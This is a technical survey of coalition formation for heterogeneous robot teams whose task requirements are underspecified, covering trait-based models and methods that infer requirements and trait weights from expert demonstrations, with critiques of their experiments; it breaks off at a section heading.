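# Forming coalitions of agents for tasks whose requirements the operator has not precisely specified

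## What coalition formation is and why it needs a task requirement

Coalition formation is the problem of dividing a group of agents into temporary teams so that the group can carry out several tasks at once. The agents may be robots, vehicles, software or people, and they usually differ in what they can do. Roboticists have tried such teams in environmental monitoring, agriculture and construction, and disaster response is a common test case. Parker and Tang (2006), in *Building Multirobot Coalitions Through Automated Task Solution Synthesis*, distinguish coalitions from ordinary teams mainly by how long they last. A coalition exists for one task, and its membership can change often.

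A person, the operator, decides what the tasks are. To choose between coalitions, an allocation method also needs a task requirement that specifies what each task takes, such as how much weight the coalition must lift or how large an area its sensors must cover. Most methods assume that the operator has written this down completely and correctly, but often the operator has not. For example, a fire chief can order the search of a collapsed building without knowing how much sensor coverage the search calls for. The requirement is then underspecified, and the missing part has to come from another source, such as records of how experts assigned teams in the past.

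### The problem and why it is hard to compute

*A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) classifies allocation problems along three axes. Each robot may handle one task at a time (ST) or several (MT). Each task may need one robot (SR) or several (MR). The available information may allow only an instantaneous assignment (IA) or also the planning of later ones (TA). Coalition formation is the class ST-MR-IA, in which each robot does one task at a time, tasks can need several robots, and robots are assigned without planning later assignments. The taxonomy covers tasks that do not depend on one another. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) also covers problems with interrelated utilities and constraints.

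When every task needs exactly one robot, the best assignment is easy to find. Gerkey and Matarić ran a standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, on problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks, and it finished in under a second on a desktop processor of the time. Forming coalitions is much harder. If each of n agents can go to any of m tasks, there are m^n possible assignments. Ten agents and three tasks give 59,049 of them; thirty agents and three tasks give about 206 trillion. A method also can't just rate each agent separately and add up the ratings, because a group that lacks a necessary device is worth nothing to the task, however able its members are otherwise. Gerkey and Matarić show that the problem is an instance of set partitioning, which is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case exactly without its running time exploding as the problem grows.

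Grouping identical agents into types greatly reduces the number of possible assignments. If the thirty agents are fifteen of one type and fifteen of another, only the number of each type sent to each task matters. There are 136 ways to split fifteen identical agents among three tasks, so there are 136 × 136 = 18,496 assignments. With many types, the number becomes unmanageable again. Präntare, Appelgren and Heintz (2021) report in *Anytime Heuristic and Monte Carlo Methods for Large-Scale Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation* that optimal methods for simultaneously forming coalitions and assigning them to tasks can handle only severely limited input sizes. Gerkey and Matarić were more hopeful about approximate methods, because airlines had long used them to schedule crews. Crew scheduling is a set partitioning problem, and these methods solved instances with hundreds of rows and columns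 in tens of seconds at most.

### What the operator has to supply

Any search for a coalition, whether exact or approximate, needs a way to distinguish good coalitions from bad ones. In *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation*, Srikanthan and Ravichandar (2021) sort existing methods into utility-based, auction-based and trait-based families. Each family uses the operator's knowledge at a different point.

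A utility-based method relies on a number for how good each coalition would be. Rahwan and colleagues note in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2009) that this usually means calculating a value for every possible coalition. Thirty agents can form more than a billion coalitions, and if the value depends on the task, each task needs its own set of values. A designer therefore writes a function to calculate them. For a single robot, Gerkey and Matarić define utility as the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost, or zero if the robot is not capable of the task or the cost exceeds the quality. The designer has to know what the task requires to write such a function, because capability and quality are judged against those requirements. Gerkey and Matarić warn that leaving out a factor that affects the final result can have catastrophic effects. Fu,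 Smith and colleagues avoid predefined utilities in *Robust Task Scheduling for Heterogeneous Robot Teams under Capability Uncertainty* (2021), partly because it is hard in practice to define a value for every team.

Auctions spread the judgment across the agents. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a scheme in which an agent with a task to hand on negotiates with agents that may be able to execute it. A companion paper, *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980), describes the announcement that opens the negotiation. The announcement contains an eligibility specification, which lists the criteria an agent must meet to bid, and a short description of the task, which agents use to rank it against other tasks. Somebody has to write both, and if the operator does not know that a load weighs 40 kg, the eligibility specification cannot rule out a coalition that can lift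 only 10 kg. Auctions also require a lot of communication, and Srikanthan and Ravichandar consider that they scale poorly with team size.

Trait-based methods describe agents and tasks in the same units. A trait is a measurable capability, such as payload or sensing area, and a task's requirement is a list of amounts, one for each trait. With M tasks and U traits, the operator supplies M × U numbers regardless of how many agents there are, which is far less work than specifying a utility for every coalition. The operator can also reuse the list when the team changes, because it isn't tied to particular robots. However, the operator must state explicitly the amounts that a utility function would leave implicit, so most of the research on missing requirements uses this model.

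### The trait model

The standard version comes from Ravichandar, Shaw and Chernova (2020), in *STRATA*, which extended earlier work on robot swarms. It uses three matrices. The trait matrix Q has one row for each agent type and one column for each trait, so that its entry q(s,u) is the amount of trait u that one agent of type s possesses. The assignment matrix X has one row for each task and one column for each agent type, and x(m,s) is the number of agents of type s sent to task m. Multiplying them gives the totals:

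Y = XQ, that is, y(m,u) = x(m,1)q(1,u) + … + x(m,S)q(S,u).

Row m of Y lists the total amount of each trait in the coalition at task m. The requirement is a matrix Y* of the same shape. An assignment succeeds if every entry of Y is at least as large as the matching entry of Y* and the assignment uses no more agents of any type than the team has.

A small example with two agent types and two tasks will serve throughout.

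| | Sensing | Mobility | Payload (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rover has | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| One drone has | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| The search task needs at least | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| or, equally good, at least | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| The debris task needs at least | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Suppose the team has two rovers and three drones. If the drones go to the search and the rovers go to the debris, the rows of X are (0, 3) and (2, 0). The totals in Y are (3, 9, 0) for the search and (6, 2, 40) for the debris, so both tasks succeed. The debris coalition has sensing and mobility that its task does not need, but this over-provisioning is harmless here.

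Ravichandar and colleagues call the "at least" condition minimum matching. They also define exact matching, in which the totals must equal the requirement and any surplus counts as an error. The distance between Y and Y* is the trait mismatch, and under minimum matching only shortfalls contribute to it. For example, if two rovers and one drone are sent to search under the requirement (9, 3, 0), their totals are (7, 5, 40). They are 2 units short on sensing, so the squared mismatch under minimum matching is 4. Under exact matching it is 4 + 4 + 1,600 = 1,608, nearly all of it from the unused payload. A zero in the requirement means "does not matter" under minimum matching and "none wanted" under exact matching, so an operator who fills in the matrix has to know which rule applies.

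A method is much more likely to find an answer if it records how much of each trait an agent type has, rather than only whether it has the trait. Ravichandar and colleagues simulated eight tasks and five agent types of 200 robots each, and compared STRATA with an earlier method that used only yes-or-no traits. With exact matching, STRATA's optimiser converged in 79 of 100 runs and the earlier method's in 10. With minimum matching, the figures were 85 and 16. STRATA also lets the traits of individual robots vary around the average for their type, but it does not allow for variation in the requirement. In each run, the researchers drew a target assignment at random and computed Y* from it, so the method always received an exact requirement that the team could meet.

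### Traits that add up and traits that do not

Multiplying X by Q makes sense only for cumulative traits, which add up across agents, such as payload, ammunition and coverage area. Speed is not cumulative, because adding more slow robots doesn't make a coalition fast. Mobility in the running example is cumulative because it scores how much ground an agent can cover in a given time, not its top speed.

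STRATA converts a non-cumulative trait, such as speed, into a yes or no using a threshold that the user sets, then counts the agents that pass. Fu and colleagues object that this count is still a cumulative trait. Suppose two robots travel at 5 m/s, three travel at 1 m/s, and the threshold is 4 m/s. The STRATA total is 2, which satisfies a requirement for two fast robots, even though a coalition that has to move together can only travel at 1 m/s. Fu and colleagues instead take the minimum over the coalition, so one slow member is enough to fail the requirement. This rule suits a convoy but not a search that needs only one fast scout to run ahead. The correct rule depends on the task, so the operator has to specify it too.

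Research practice is looser than the definitions. For experiments in the video game StarCraft II, Srikanthan and Ravichandar applied a speed threshold and inverted the delay between attacks so that it would add up sensibly, but they still summed how far each unit can see. The requirements they inferred include sight totals of 273 to 402, which reflect the number of units more than their vision, since no unit in the game data they list sees farther than 10.

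### How a requirement can be left open

The simplest gap in a task requirement is an unknown amount. The operator knows that the debris task requires payload capacity but not how much the debris weighs. A small error in the estimated weight can change the number of rovers needed, since 40 kg takes two rovers and 41 kg takes three.

Sometimes the operator does not know which traits matter to a task. Mallampati and Ravichandar (2023), in *Inferring Implicit Trait Preferences for Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Teams*, point out that existing methods tend to treat all traits as equally important. Such methods may assign scarce agents to a task for capabilities that contribute nothing to its success.

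A task may also have several strategies, which are alternative requirements, any one of which is enough. Srikanthan and Ravichandar use the word only for approaches that differ in kind, such as searching from the air or from the ground, and not for a choice between a helicopter and a fixed-wing aircraft. The search task above has two strategies. If the operator mentions only the first, (9, 3), the description is true but incomplete, and a team of two rovers and three drones must use all its agents to meet it, since their totals are 9 and 11. Nobody is then left to move debris. Combining the two types in equal numbers can also fail. Two rovers and two drones have totals of (8, 8), which satisfy neither strategy, though three agents of a single type would have been enough.

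Other needs become apparent only after work begins. A debris pile that looks like 40 kg from above may hide a steel beam that even a careful operator could not have included in the requirement. Gerkey and Matarić treat sensor noise and changes in the environment as limits on coordination that lie outside the allocation problem. Parker and Tang describe a related difficulty, where the way to do a task depends so heavily on the available robots that nobody can specify it in advance. Their robots share sensor information, so a robot that cannot work out its own position can still reach its goal if a teammate supplies that position. Whether the task "requires" a positioning sensor on that robot therefore depends on which other robots are in the coalition.

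Finally, the goal itself may be ambiguous. "Check the east wing" could mean looking for survivors or inspecting the walls for cracks. This differs from a choice of strategies, where any of them will do, because the operator meant only one reading of the order. It also differs from an unknown weight, such as that of the debris, because no measurement at the site will reveal what the operator meant.

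If a method fills one of these gaps with the wrong figure, or the operator states a wrong figure, the requirement is misspecified, and no one can detect the error from the equation Y = XQ.

### Is it easier to show a solution than to state it?

Much of the work on missing requirements rests on the claim that experts can solve an allocation problem more easily than they can explain the requirements they were trying to satisfy. If so, it makes sense to collect demonstrations, which are recorded cases of an expert assigning a known team, and infer the requirements from them. Srikanthan and Ravichandar write that prior work has demonstrated this difficulty in explaining requirements, and cite three psychology papers.

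One of the three, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Laine's *How do people learn to allocate resources?* (2003), compares two models of how people learn to allocate. In two studies, participants repeatedly divided capital among three financial assets. In one model, people form expectations from their whole history of decisions. In the other, they compare the present decision only with the most successful one so far. The second model predicted behaviour better. This comparison gives no evidence on whether participants could have stated a requirement or a strategy. Participants improved substantially but still often failed to find the best allocation. This is a problem for learning from demonstrations, because people who cannot state a good requirement may not demonstrate one either.

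Another of the three is a 2006 paper by Rieskamp and Otto on how people learn to select strategies. According to the summary of the theory in *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008), people hold expectations about the strategies they know, choose among the strategies in proportion to those expectations, and update the expectations with experience. The theory fits the idea that experts have more than one strategy for a task, but it has little to do with putting a strategy into words.

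The remaining paper, Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review *Telling more than we can know*, does bear on the claim. They argued that people often have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and offer plausible explanations instead. But explaining a judgment is different from writing down how many kilograms a team must lift, which an engineer can read off a data sheet.

Srikanthan and Ravichandar also appeal to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour and which engineers have used successfully for autonomous flight and robot manipulation. Those successes show that learning from demonstrations can work, but not that the same people would have done worse by stating the goal. The coalition experiments do not show this either, because no operator in them tried to state a requirement and failed. A computer generated the 240 demonstrations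 in the numerical study, and the researchers built the StarCraft II demonstrations from combinations of units that won.

The premise is plausible for trade-offs among several traits, because an expert may be able to judge what makes a good team without having a formula for it. It is much less plausible for a single physical quantity, such as the weight of the debris. Researchers could test the premise directly by having the same operators both state a requirement and demonstrate an allocation, then comparing how the resulting coalitions perform.

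### Current methods still take the requirement as given

Allocation methods have become far more capable, but they still assume that the task's requirements are known. *Modeling and Optimizing the Provisioning of Exhaustible Capabilities for Simultaneous Task Allocation* (Park, Ravichandar and Hutchinson, 2026) presents TRAITS, a framework that assigns tasks and schedules them. It handles batteries, deadlines and traits that run out with use, such as a tank of chemicals, and lets a trait count as cumulative in one task and non-cumulative in another. In 300 simulated warehouse problems, all of its plans were feasible, compared with 51.7 and 63.6 per cent for two earlier frameworks, which do not model batteries or rates of delivery.

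A plan is feasible here if it meets the matrix Y*. The inputs include Y* and a second matrix of the same size, which gives the rate at which each coalition must deliver each trait. Ravichandar also co-wrote the 2021 paper on requirements that operators cannot state, so the choice to take Y* as given appears deliberate; the two projects deal with different parts of the problem. But the richer model requires the operator to specify more. In the rover and drone example, which has two tasks and three traits, the operator must supply up to twelve numbers instead of the six in Y*, not counting any deadlines.

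## Recovering requirements from an expert's past allocations

A fire service that has dealt with many collapsed buildings has records of the teams it sent and the tasks it gave them. If the teams succeeded, those records contain information about what the tasks required, even if nobody wrote the amounts down. Srikanthan and Ravichandar use such records to fill in a missing requirement. Their method adds up the traits of each coalition an expert formed and groups similar totals into strategies. When a new team arrives, the method selects one strategy for each task and assigns the agents accordingly.

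### Copying an allocation and recovering a goal

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behavioural cloning trains a model to map each situation to the action the expert took. In coalition formation, the situation is the team and the action is the assignment. Copying fails when the team changes, because a team that has only drones cannot copy an assignment that sent three rovers on a search.

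*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function, which scores how good each situation or action is, from observed optimal behaviour. An agent that has the reward function can use it in circumstances that no expert has demonstrated. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. The paper proposes choosing a reward that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert, as judged by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward.

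Srikanthan and Ravichandar put a task requirement in the place of the reward and call their approach similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning. Their technique is quite different, though, because it does not look for the requirement that would make the expert's coalition better than the others the expert could have formed. That would be hard to do, since their demonstrations record who went to each task and what each agent type can do, but not how many agents stayed behind. Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent facing the same problem as the expert can do well without knowing the goal, but this is little help here because a team of different agents has to know what the task needs.

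*Imitation Learning for Task Allocation* (Duvallet and Stentz, 2010) applied learning from demonstrations to multi-robot allocation. The robots divide up tasks through a market, and the method learns from an expert's allocations how to bias the prices so that the market produces similar solutions. It was tested on a team fighting fires that spread between buildings and on an adversarial game in which teams compete for points. A designer would struggle to model the fire or the opponent well enough to calculate utilities. Srikanthan and Ravichandar object that the method assumes a single strategy and that its tests do not show it working for teams unseen in training. Biased prices also leave task requirements implicit, so an operator cannot tell from them how much sensing a search needs, for example.

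### From coalitions to strategies

Each demonstration records an assignment matrix X and the team's trait matrix Q, so the method can calculate each coalition's total traits as XQ. A coalition of three rovers sent to the search has totals of (9, 3) in sensing and mobility, which do not identify its members as rovers.

The method then clusters the totals separately for each task. Srikanthan and Ravichandar use agglomerative clustering, which starts with each demonstration in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. A tree diagram called a dendrogram shows the distance at which each merge happened. An engineer uses it to choose a cut-off distance and keeps the clusters that exist at that distance. In the running example, suppose that some fire chiefs sent three rovers to the search and others sent three drones, giving totals of (9, 3) and (3, 9). Identical totals merge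 at distance zero, while the two groups lie about 8.5 units apart, so any cut-off in between gives two clusters.

Finally, the mean of each cluster becomes one strategy:

ŷ(m,r) = (sum of the totals in cluster r of task m) ÷ (number of demonstrations in that cluster).

The hat distinguishes an inferred amount from the true requirement y*. Srikanthan and Ravichandar chose the mean because it evens out noise in individual demonstrations.

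Strategies are supposed to differ in kind, but a clustering algorithm works only with distances. Suppose a cautious chief sends six rovers to the same search. The totals (18, 6) are about 9.5 units from (9, 3), farther than the drones' totals are. Any cut-off that separates rovers from drones therefore also counts the cautious chief's larger team of rovers as an extra strategy.

Units matter for the same reason. The published equations use raw amounts, so a trait recorded in thousands outweighs one recorded in tens. In the StarCraft II experiment, the inferred health totals run from 2,010 to 3,225 and the armour totals from 0 to 30. Unless someone rescales the totals first, armour barely affects which demonstrations count as similar. Later work by Mallampati and Ravichandar gives each trait a weight.

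### Choosing strategies and coalitions together

A new team brings its own trait matrix Q and a number N(s) of available agents of each type s. The method has to decide how many agents of each type go to each task, x(m,s), and which strategy each task follows. A selector z(m,r) equals 1 if task m follows strategy r and 0 otherwise. The optimisation problem is to minimise

Σ over tasks m and strategies r of z(m,r) × ‖ŷ(m,r) − y(m)‖²,

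where y(m) is the coalition's total traits, subject to three conditions:

- the tasks together use no more than N(s) agents of each type s;
- each task follows exactly one strategy;
- every trait total in y(m) is at least as large as the chosen strategy asks.

The last condition is the minimum matching rule, and the objective is the exact mismatch, so the optimal coalitions meet the requirement with as little surplus as possible. Since agents come in whole numbers, the problem is an integer program, and Srikanthan and Ravichandar warn that solving it may not give the global optimum.

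The method has to make these choices for all tasks at once, because the tasks draw on the same agents. Suppose three rovers and three drones have to carry out a search and move 40 kg of debris, which takes two rovers. The search alone could follow either strategy with zero mismatch. But meeting (9, 3) requires either all three rovers, or two rovers and all three drones, which leaves at most one rover for the debris. Only (3, 9) leaves enough agents for both tasks, so the solution is to assign three drones to the search and two rovers to the debris, with one rover idle.

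The objective has no term for the number of agents, so the program does not favour smaller coalitions. If the chief who sent six rovers has added (18, 6) to the list of strategies, and the new team has six rovers and no other tasks, then sending three rovers and sending six both give a mismatch of zero.

When the team is too small to satisfy any combination of strategies, the method solves the problem without the "at least" condition, keeping the limits on agents and the rule of one strategy per task. For example, two rovers and two drones cannot satisfy either search strategy. The relaxed program sensibly assigns both drones to the search, for a squared mismatch of 10, and both rovers to the debris, which they can still move.

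The relaxation can also do harm, because it removes the condition for every task, including those that are still achievable. Suppose the chiefs usually sent two rovers to the debris but sometimes three, and the mean was 45 kg. The full program sends three rovers. If a shortage of drones makes the search impossible, the relaxation removes the debris condition too, and the objective penalizes a surplus as heavily as a shortfall. The program then sends two rovers, because they are only 5 kg short while three would be 15 kg over, even if a third rover is available.

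### Why the average of good coalitions can be a bad one

If one assumes that each task has a single requirement, the obvious way to estimate it is to average all the demonstrations. In the example, an equal number of rover and drone demonstrations gives a mean of (6, 6). Suppose the search is the only task and the team has three rovers and three drones. The closest coalition that satisfies (6, 6) is two of each, which provides (8, 8). This uses one agent too many and meets neither (9, 3) nor (3, 9). If the coalition only has to be as close as possible to (6, 6), the best choice is two agents of one type and one of the other. That provides (7, 5) or (5, 7), which also fails to meet either strategy's requirement.

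Every demonstration behind this average succeeded, but the requirement has two separate solutions and the average lies between them. Averaging can still produce a working coalition by chance. If the same team must also move the debris, that task takes two rovers, and the coalition that meets (6, 6) becomes one rover and three drones. Its totals of (6, 10) satisfy the drone strategy.

### The three experiments

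Srikanthan and Ravichandar compared their method with three simpler versions of it. One uses the overall average as the only requirement. Another finds the clusters but picks a strategy at random for each task. A third skips clustering and treats each demonstration as a strategy. They also compared it with random assignment, which ignores requirements, and, in the simulation only, with behavioural cloning.

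The simulation had four agent types, three traits and three tasks, with three strategies for each task. Each type had between 6 and 33 agents. The researchers supplied 240 demonstrations and tested the methods on 60 new teams, some with too few agents and some with more than enough. The clustering found three strategies for every task, the same number the researchers had built in. The full method had the lowest trait mismatch, whether or not surplus counted as an error, and all differences were significant at p < 0.00001. Averaging led to larger shortfalls, and choosing a strategy at random led to more over-provisioning. The pattern was similar in 20 further datasets with two to ten agent types and two to five tasks.

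Behavioural cloning did worse on shortfalls than every other method, including random assignment. It also used the fewest agents, while random assignment used every available agent, which helps on a measure that ignores surplus. The neural network had only 240 examples to learn how to map whole teams to whole assignments, and it could not enforce the limit on agents. This is a weak form of copying, so its failure is little evidence of how better forms would perform.

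Clustering reduced the method's average time per team from 1,068 seconds to 11. Three strategies for each of three tasks give 27 combinations to consider, compared with about 13.8 million for 240 strategies per task.

The second experiment used StarCraft II. The team had to fight four battles at once, each against 10 Stalkers and 15 Zealots, two of the game's unit types. Nine demonstrations represented three strategies. The test used ten new teams, some of which included Roaches, a unit type absent from the demonstrations. The game's built-in AI controlled the individual units so that differences in tactics would not obscure differences between coalitions.

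The last experiment took place on the Robotarium, a publicly accessible robot testbed. A team of five ground robots, four aerial robots, three miniature ground robots and one miniature aerial robot had to move 50 pounds of debris, search an urban area and retrieve objects from a narrow passage. Every task had a ground strategy and an aerial one, and the researchers evaluated 100 possible coalitions for each task. Srikanthan (2021) gives the success rates for both experiments in a master's thesis on the same method, *Learning Task Requirements for Coalition Formation in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems*.

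| Method | StarCraft II success (%) | Robotarium success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, with strategies and coalitions chosen together | 83.0 | 100 |
| Every demonstration as its own strategy | 70.5 | not reported |
| Clustering, with a random choice of strategy | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| Random assignment | 48.1 | 19.7 |
| One average requirement | 30.0 | 0 |

When Srikanthan and Ravichandar presented the work at AAMAS 2022, a conference on multi-agent systems, they said the key finding from StarCraft II was that averaging did harm.

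### How much of the success the set-up explains

Both measures of trait mismatch compare a coalition with the inferred strategies, not with the true ones. The full method minimises nearly the same quantity that the researchers use to score it, while the other methods minimise a different quantity or none. For example, a method that picks strategies at random can at best tie with one that picks the best strategy, provided that the solver finds the optimum. The researchers knew the true requirements in the simulation and could have scored every method against them. They report that the number of clusters was right, but not how close the inferred amounts were to the true ones.

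Read literally, the published formula for the measure meant to ignore surplus counts a coalition as short only if it falls below the requirement in every trait. The (8, 8) coalition falls below (9, 3) in sensing but not in mobility, so on that reading it gets a perfect score of zero even though it satisfies neither strategy.

In the Robotarium experiment, the inferred strategies include headcounts. The search task can be done with 8 m² of coverage and either four ground robots or four aerial robots. If the demonstrations divide evenly between these two strategies, their average is two robots of each type, which satisfies neither. Averaging's score of zero therefore follows almost directly from counting "ground robots" and "aerial robots" as traits. The design also explains much of the poor score for choosing strategies at random. For this team, the headcounts rule out at least six of the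 eight ways to pick one strategy for each of the three tasks. Srikanthan and Ravichandar attribute their own method's 100 per cent to its coalitions satisfying the trait requirements, so the experiment mainly confirms that the optimiser works.

StarCraft II is a better test because the game's rules determine who wins, regardless of the inferred requirement. The rise from 54.0 to 83.0 per cent is good evidence that a team should choose its strategy to fit its members. However, the sample is small. Srikanthan and Ravichandar mention only two failures among ten teams, both by teams with too few agents, and do not explain how this gives 83.0 per cent.

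The comparison between averaging and random assignment is less clear than it looks from the numbers. Srikanthan and Ravichandar suspect that random assignment did well because it sometimes hit on strategies missing from the demonstrations. Another, simpler explanation is army size. Random assignment sent every available unit into battle, while averaging held some back, and a larger army has an advantage whatever its composition.

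### When the expert's surplus becomes a requirement

The running example has so far left payload out of the search totals, but the method includes it. Three rovers carry 60 kg between them, so the method infers (9, 3, 60) as the rover strategy for the search, although a search needs no payload. A new team whose rovers have the same sensors but no cargo bed would fail this requirement, even though it could do the search.

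A demonstration can overstate a task's requirements even when the expert sends no more robots than necessary. If the expert's rovers carry 25 kg each, moving 40 kg of debris takes two of them, and the demonstration records 50 kg. A new team with 20 kg rovers that treats 50 kg as the requirement will send three rovers when two would be enough. Liu, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Optimizing the Efficacy of Spatio-Temporal Task Allocation*, call the underlying restriction realizability: robots with payloads of 5, 10 and 15 pounds can't form a coalition with a total payload of exactly 8 or 18 pounds.

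Treating the mean as a minimum adds a further error. Unless all the demonstrations in a cluster have identical totals, some fall below the mean in at least one trait, so the requirement excludes coalitions that the expert sent and that succeeded. If three chiefs each moved the debris with 40 kg of payload and a fourth used 60 kg, the requirement becomes 45 kg, and three of the four coalitions no longer qualify.

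The StarCraft II strategies show the problem. Dividing their inferred totals by the traits of individual units shows that one strategy came from an army of 15 Stalkers and about 14 Zealots, another from about 45 Marines, and the last from 21 Zealots and 9 Marauders. (The Marines' rate of damage to ground targets does not fit. It repeats their total for range and looks like a misprint.) Each strategy therefore describes the traits of a particular army, including those that had nothing to do with winning. The Marine strategy requires 268 points of attack against flying targets, and the strategy with Stalkers requires 195, although the enemy's Stalkers and Zealots both fight on the ground.

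Such leftovers matter most for new agent types. Roaches cannot attack flying targets, so a coalition of Roaches can never satisfy either of those two strategies. The remaining strategy requires 1,050 points of shield because the Zealots in the demonstrations had that much, even though the Marines won with none. The published table gives a Roach only 16 points, so the coalition would need 66 Roaches to meet that requirement.

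Inverse reinforcement learning faces a related ambiguity, which varied demonstrations can partly resolve. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier results showing that, under standard assumptions, demonstrations in a single environment leave the reward ambiguous, while demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can settle it. Varied teams could similarly help reveal what a coalition needs. If one chief searches successfully with rovers that carry 60 kg in total and another with rovers that carry nothing, payload cannot be necessary. The clustering method uses this evidence only by accident. With a small cut-off, it keeps the two cases as separate strategies, and a new team without payload can follow (9, 3, 0). With a large cut-off, it merges them into (9, 3, 30), which the same team cannot meet.

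A method can also infer that something is forbidden when experts merely had no reason to do it. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) grouped 20 recorded routes across a grid by the preferences of the simulated experts who made them, and inferred which squares were forbidden to all. Their algorithm correctly identified the water that no expert could cross, but it also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because neither kind of expert had any reason to go there.

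### Poor demonstrations, new tasks and later work

Srikanthan and Ravichandar say a key limitation is that their method relies on high-quality demonstrations. A failed coalition recorded as a success lowers the mean. If two chiefs send 40 kg of payload capacity to a 40 kg pile and another sends 20 kg, the inferred requirement is 33 kg, and a new robot that can lift 35 kg appears to be enough. Srikanthan's thesis also proposes a separate method for poor demonstrations that come with scores, but it looks for one best requirement per task, not several strategies.

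The other limitation they name is that the method cannot handle new tasks, because it learns each task's strategies from demonstrations of that task. Even a variation on a known task counts as new, since the method does not describe tasks in any way. A building twice the size presumably needs more sensing, but (9, 3) contains nothing that would scale with floor area. Duvallet and Stentz's method has an advantage here in principle. According to Srikanthan and Ravichandar, it learns weights on features of the task, and a fire of a new size still has those features.

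Little published work builds directly on the clustering method. Mallampati and Ravichandar's 2023 follow-up went back to one mean per task and assumed that every demonstration was optimal, which brings back the averaging problem wherever experts use more than one strategy. Liu and colleagues, including Ravichandar, cite the method but criticise its whole family for treating a coalition that just misses the requirement as a complete failure and giving no credit for exceeding it. They replace the threshold with a map from traits to performance, learned by trying out coalitions instead of collecting demonstrations.

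Other recent work on learning from demonstrations addresses different problems. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) uses recordings of what team members observed and did to infer a model of each member's behavior, not the task's requirements. *SADCHER* (2025), a paper on scheduling coalitions of different robots in real time, describes methods that learn by imitating optimal solutions and notes that producing this training data takes a lot of computation. In these methods an algorithm replaces the human expert, and it can compute optimal solutions only if each task's requirements are already specified.

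## Working out which capabilities the expert cared about

Srikanthan and Ravichandar's method makes the 60 kg of payload that three rovers happen to carry part of the requirement for a search, which can leave too few agents for other tasks. Suppose a new team has three rovers and three camera robots, which match the rovers in sensing and mobility but cannot carry anything. Supplying 60 kg takes all three rovers, so they all have to search and none is left to move the debris. If payload did not count, the camera robots could do the search and two rovers could move the debris.

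Mallampati and Ravichandar use the demonstrations to estimate how much each trait matters to each task, mainly from how consistent the trait is across the coalitions the expert chose for that task. If the coalitions sent to a search always have about the same sensing, while their payload varies widely, the expert was probably aiming for a certain amount of sensing. This evidence is weaker when the available agents hardly differ in the trait, since the expert then had little choice.

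Roboticists had already used the first half of this idea to control single robots. In Mronga and Kirchner's *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation* (2020), a robot learns from demonstrations how to move an object with two arms. The demonstrations start in different places and end in the same one. The position of each arm relative to the robot's base therefore varies a lot between demonstrations at first, so its weight starts low and rises during the task. The position of one arm relative to the other hardly varies, and its weight is high throughout.

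### The weight formula

The method uses two coefficients of variation. A coefficient of variation is a standard deviation divided by a mean, so it does not depend on the unit of measurement. The first, observed variation, describes how much the coalition totals for task m and trait u differ between demonstrations:

CVobs(m,u) = standard deviation of y(m,u) ÷ mean of y(m,u).

The second, inherent diversity, describes how much the agent types themselves differ in the trait, across all the teams in the demonstrations:

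CVdiv(u) = standard deviation of q(s,u) ÷ mean of q(s,u).

The weight of the trait combines them, with the cosine in radians:

W = (CVdiv/2) · cos(2·CVobs + 0.5) + 0.5.

A trait with a weight near 1 is important to the task, and one with a weight near 0 is not. Suppose half the search coalitions had 9 units of sensing and the other half had 11. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so CVobs is 0.1. If half the coalitions had 5 kg of payload and the other half had 95 kg, CVobs for payload is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.9. With a CVdiv of 0.8 for both traits, sensing gets a weight of about 0.81 and payload about 0.23.

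If the agent types do not differ, CVdiv is 0 and the weight is always 0.5, which Mallampati and Ravichandar interpret as no information. Low diversity also keeps the weight close to 0.5. With a CVdiv of 0.2, the weight stays between about 0.42 and 0.59 for any CVobs from 0 to 1.

Mallampati and Ravichandar picked the cosine because it decreases over the range they wanted and because CVdiv can stretch or flatten it, not because it follows from a theory of how experts choose. They set the constants for coefficients between 0 and 1, but a coefficient of variation can exceed 1, and the cosine rises again once CVobs passes about 1.32. If one search coalition in ten carried 60 kg and the other nine carried nothing, CVobs would be 3. With a CVdiv of 0.8, payload would get a weight of 0.89, more than the 0.85 a perfectly consistent trait gets. Anyone who uses the formula should cap both coefficients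 at 1.

### What the diversity term measures

The idea behind the diversity term comes partly from child psychology. In an experiment reported in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), preschool children watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box, then chose which of three toys the puppet liked. Each child did this twice. On average, children chose the disc 0.96 times out of two when the box held only red discs, 1.29 times when half the toys were red discs, and 1.67 times when only 18 per cent were. These details come from *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014).

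Lucas and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people are more likely to choose what they value more. In this model, a choice without alternatives is uninformative, which agrees with the weight of 0.5 for a trait that does not vary. But the children also used the proportion of each kind of toy in a box, which CVdiv does not measure. CVdiv counts each agent type once per team, however many agents of that type there are, so it would have the same value for the boxes with 50 and 18 per cent red discs, which contain the same two kinds of toy.

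CVdiv also pools the teams. If one fire station has only rovers that carry 20 kg and another has only rovers that carry 5 kg, CVdiv for payload is 0.6, even though neither chief could choose how much each rover carries.

### Allocating agents with the weights

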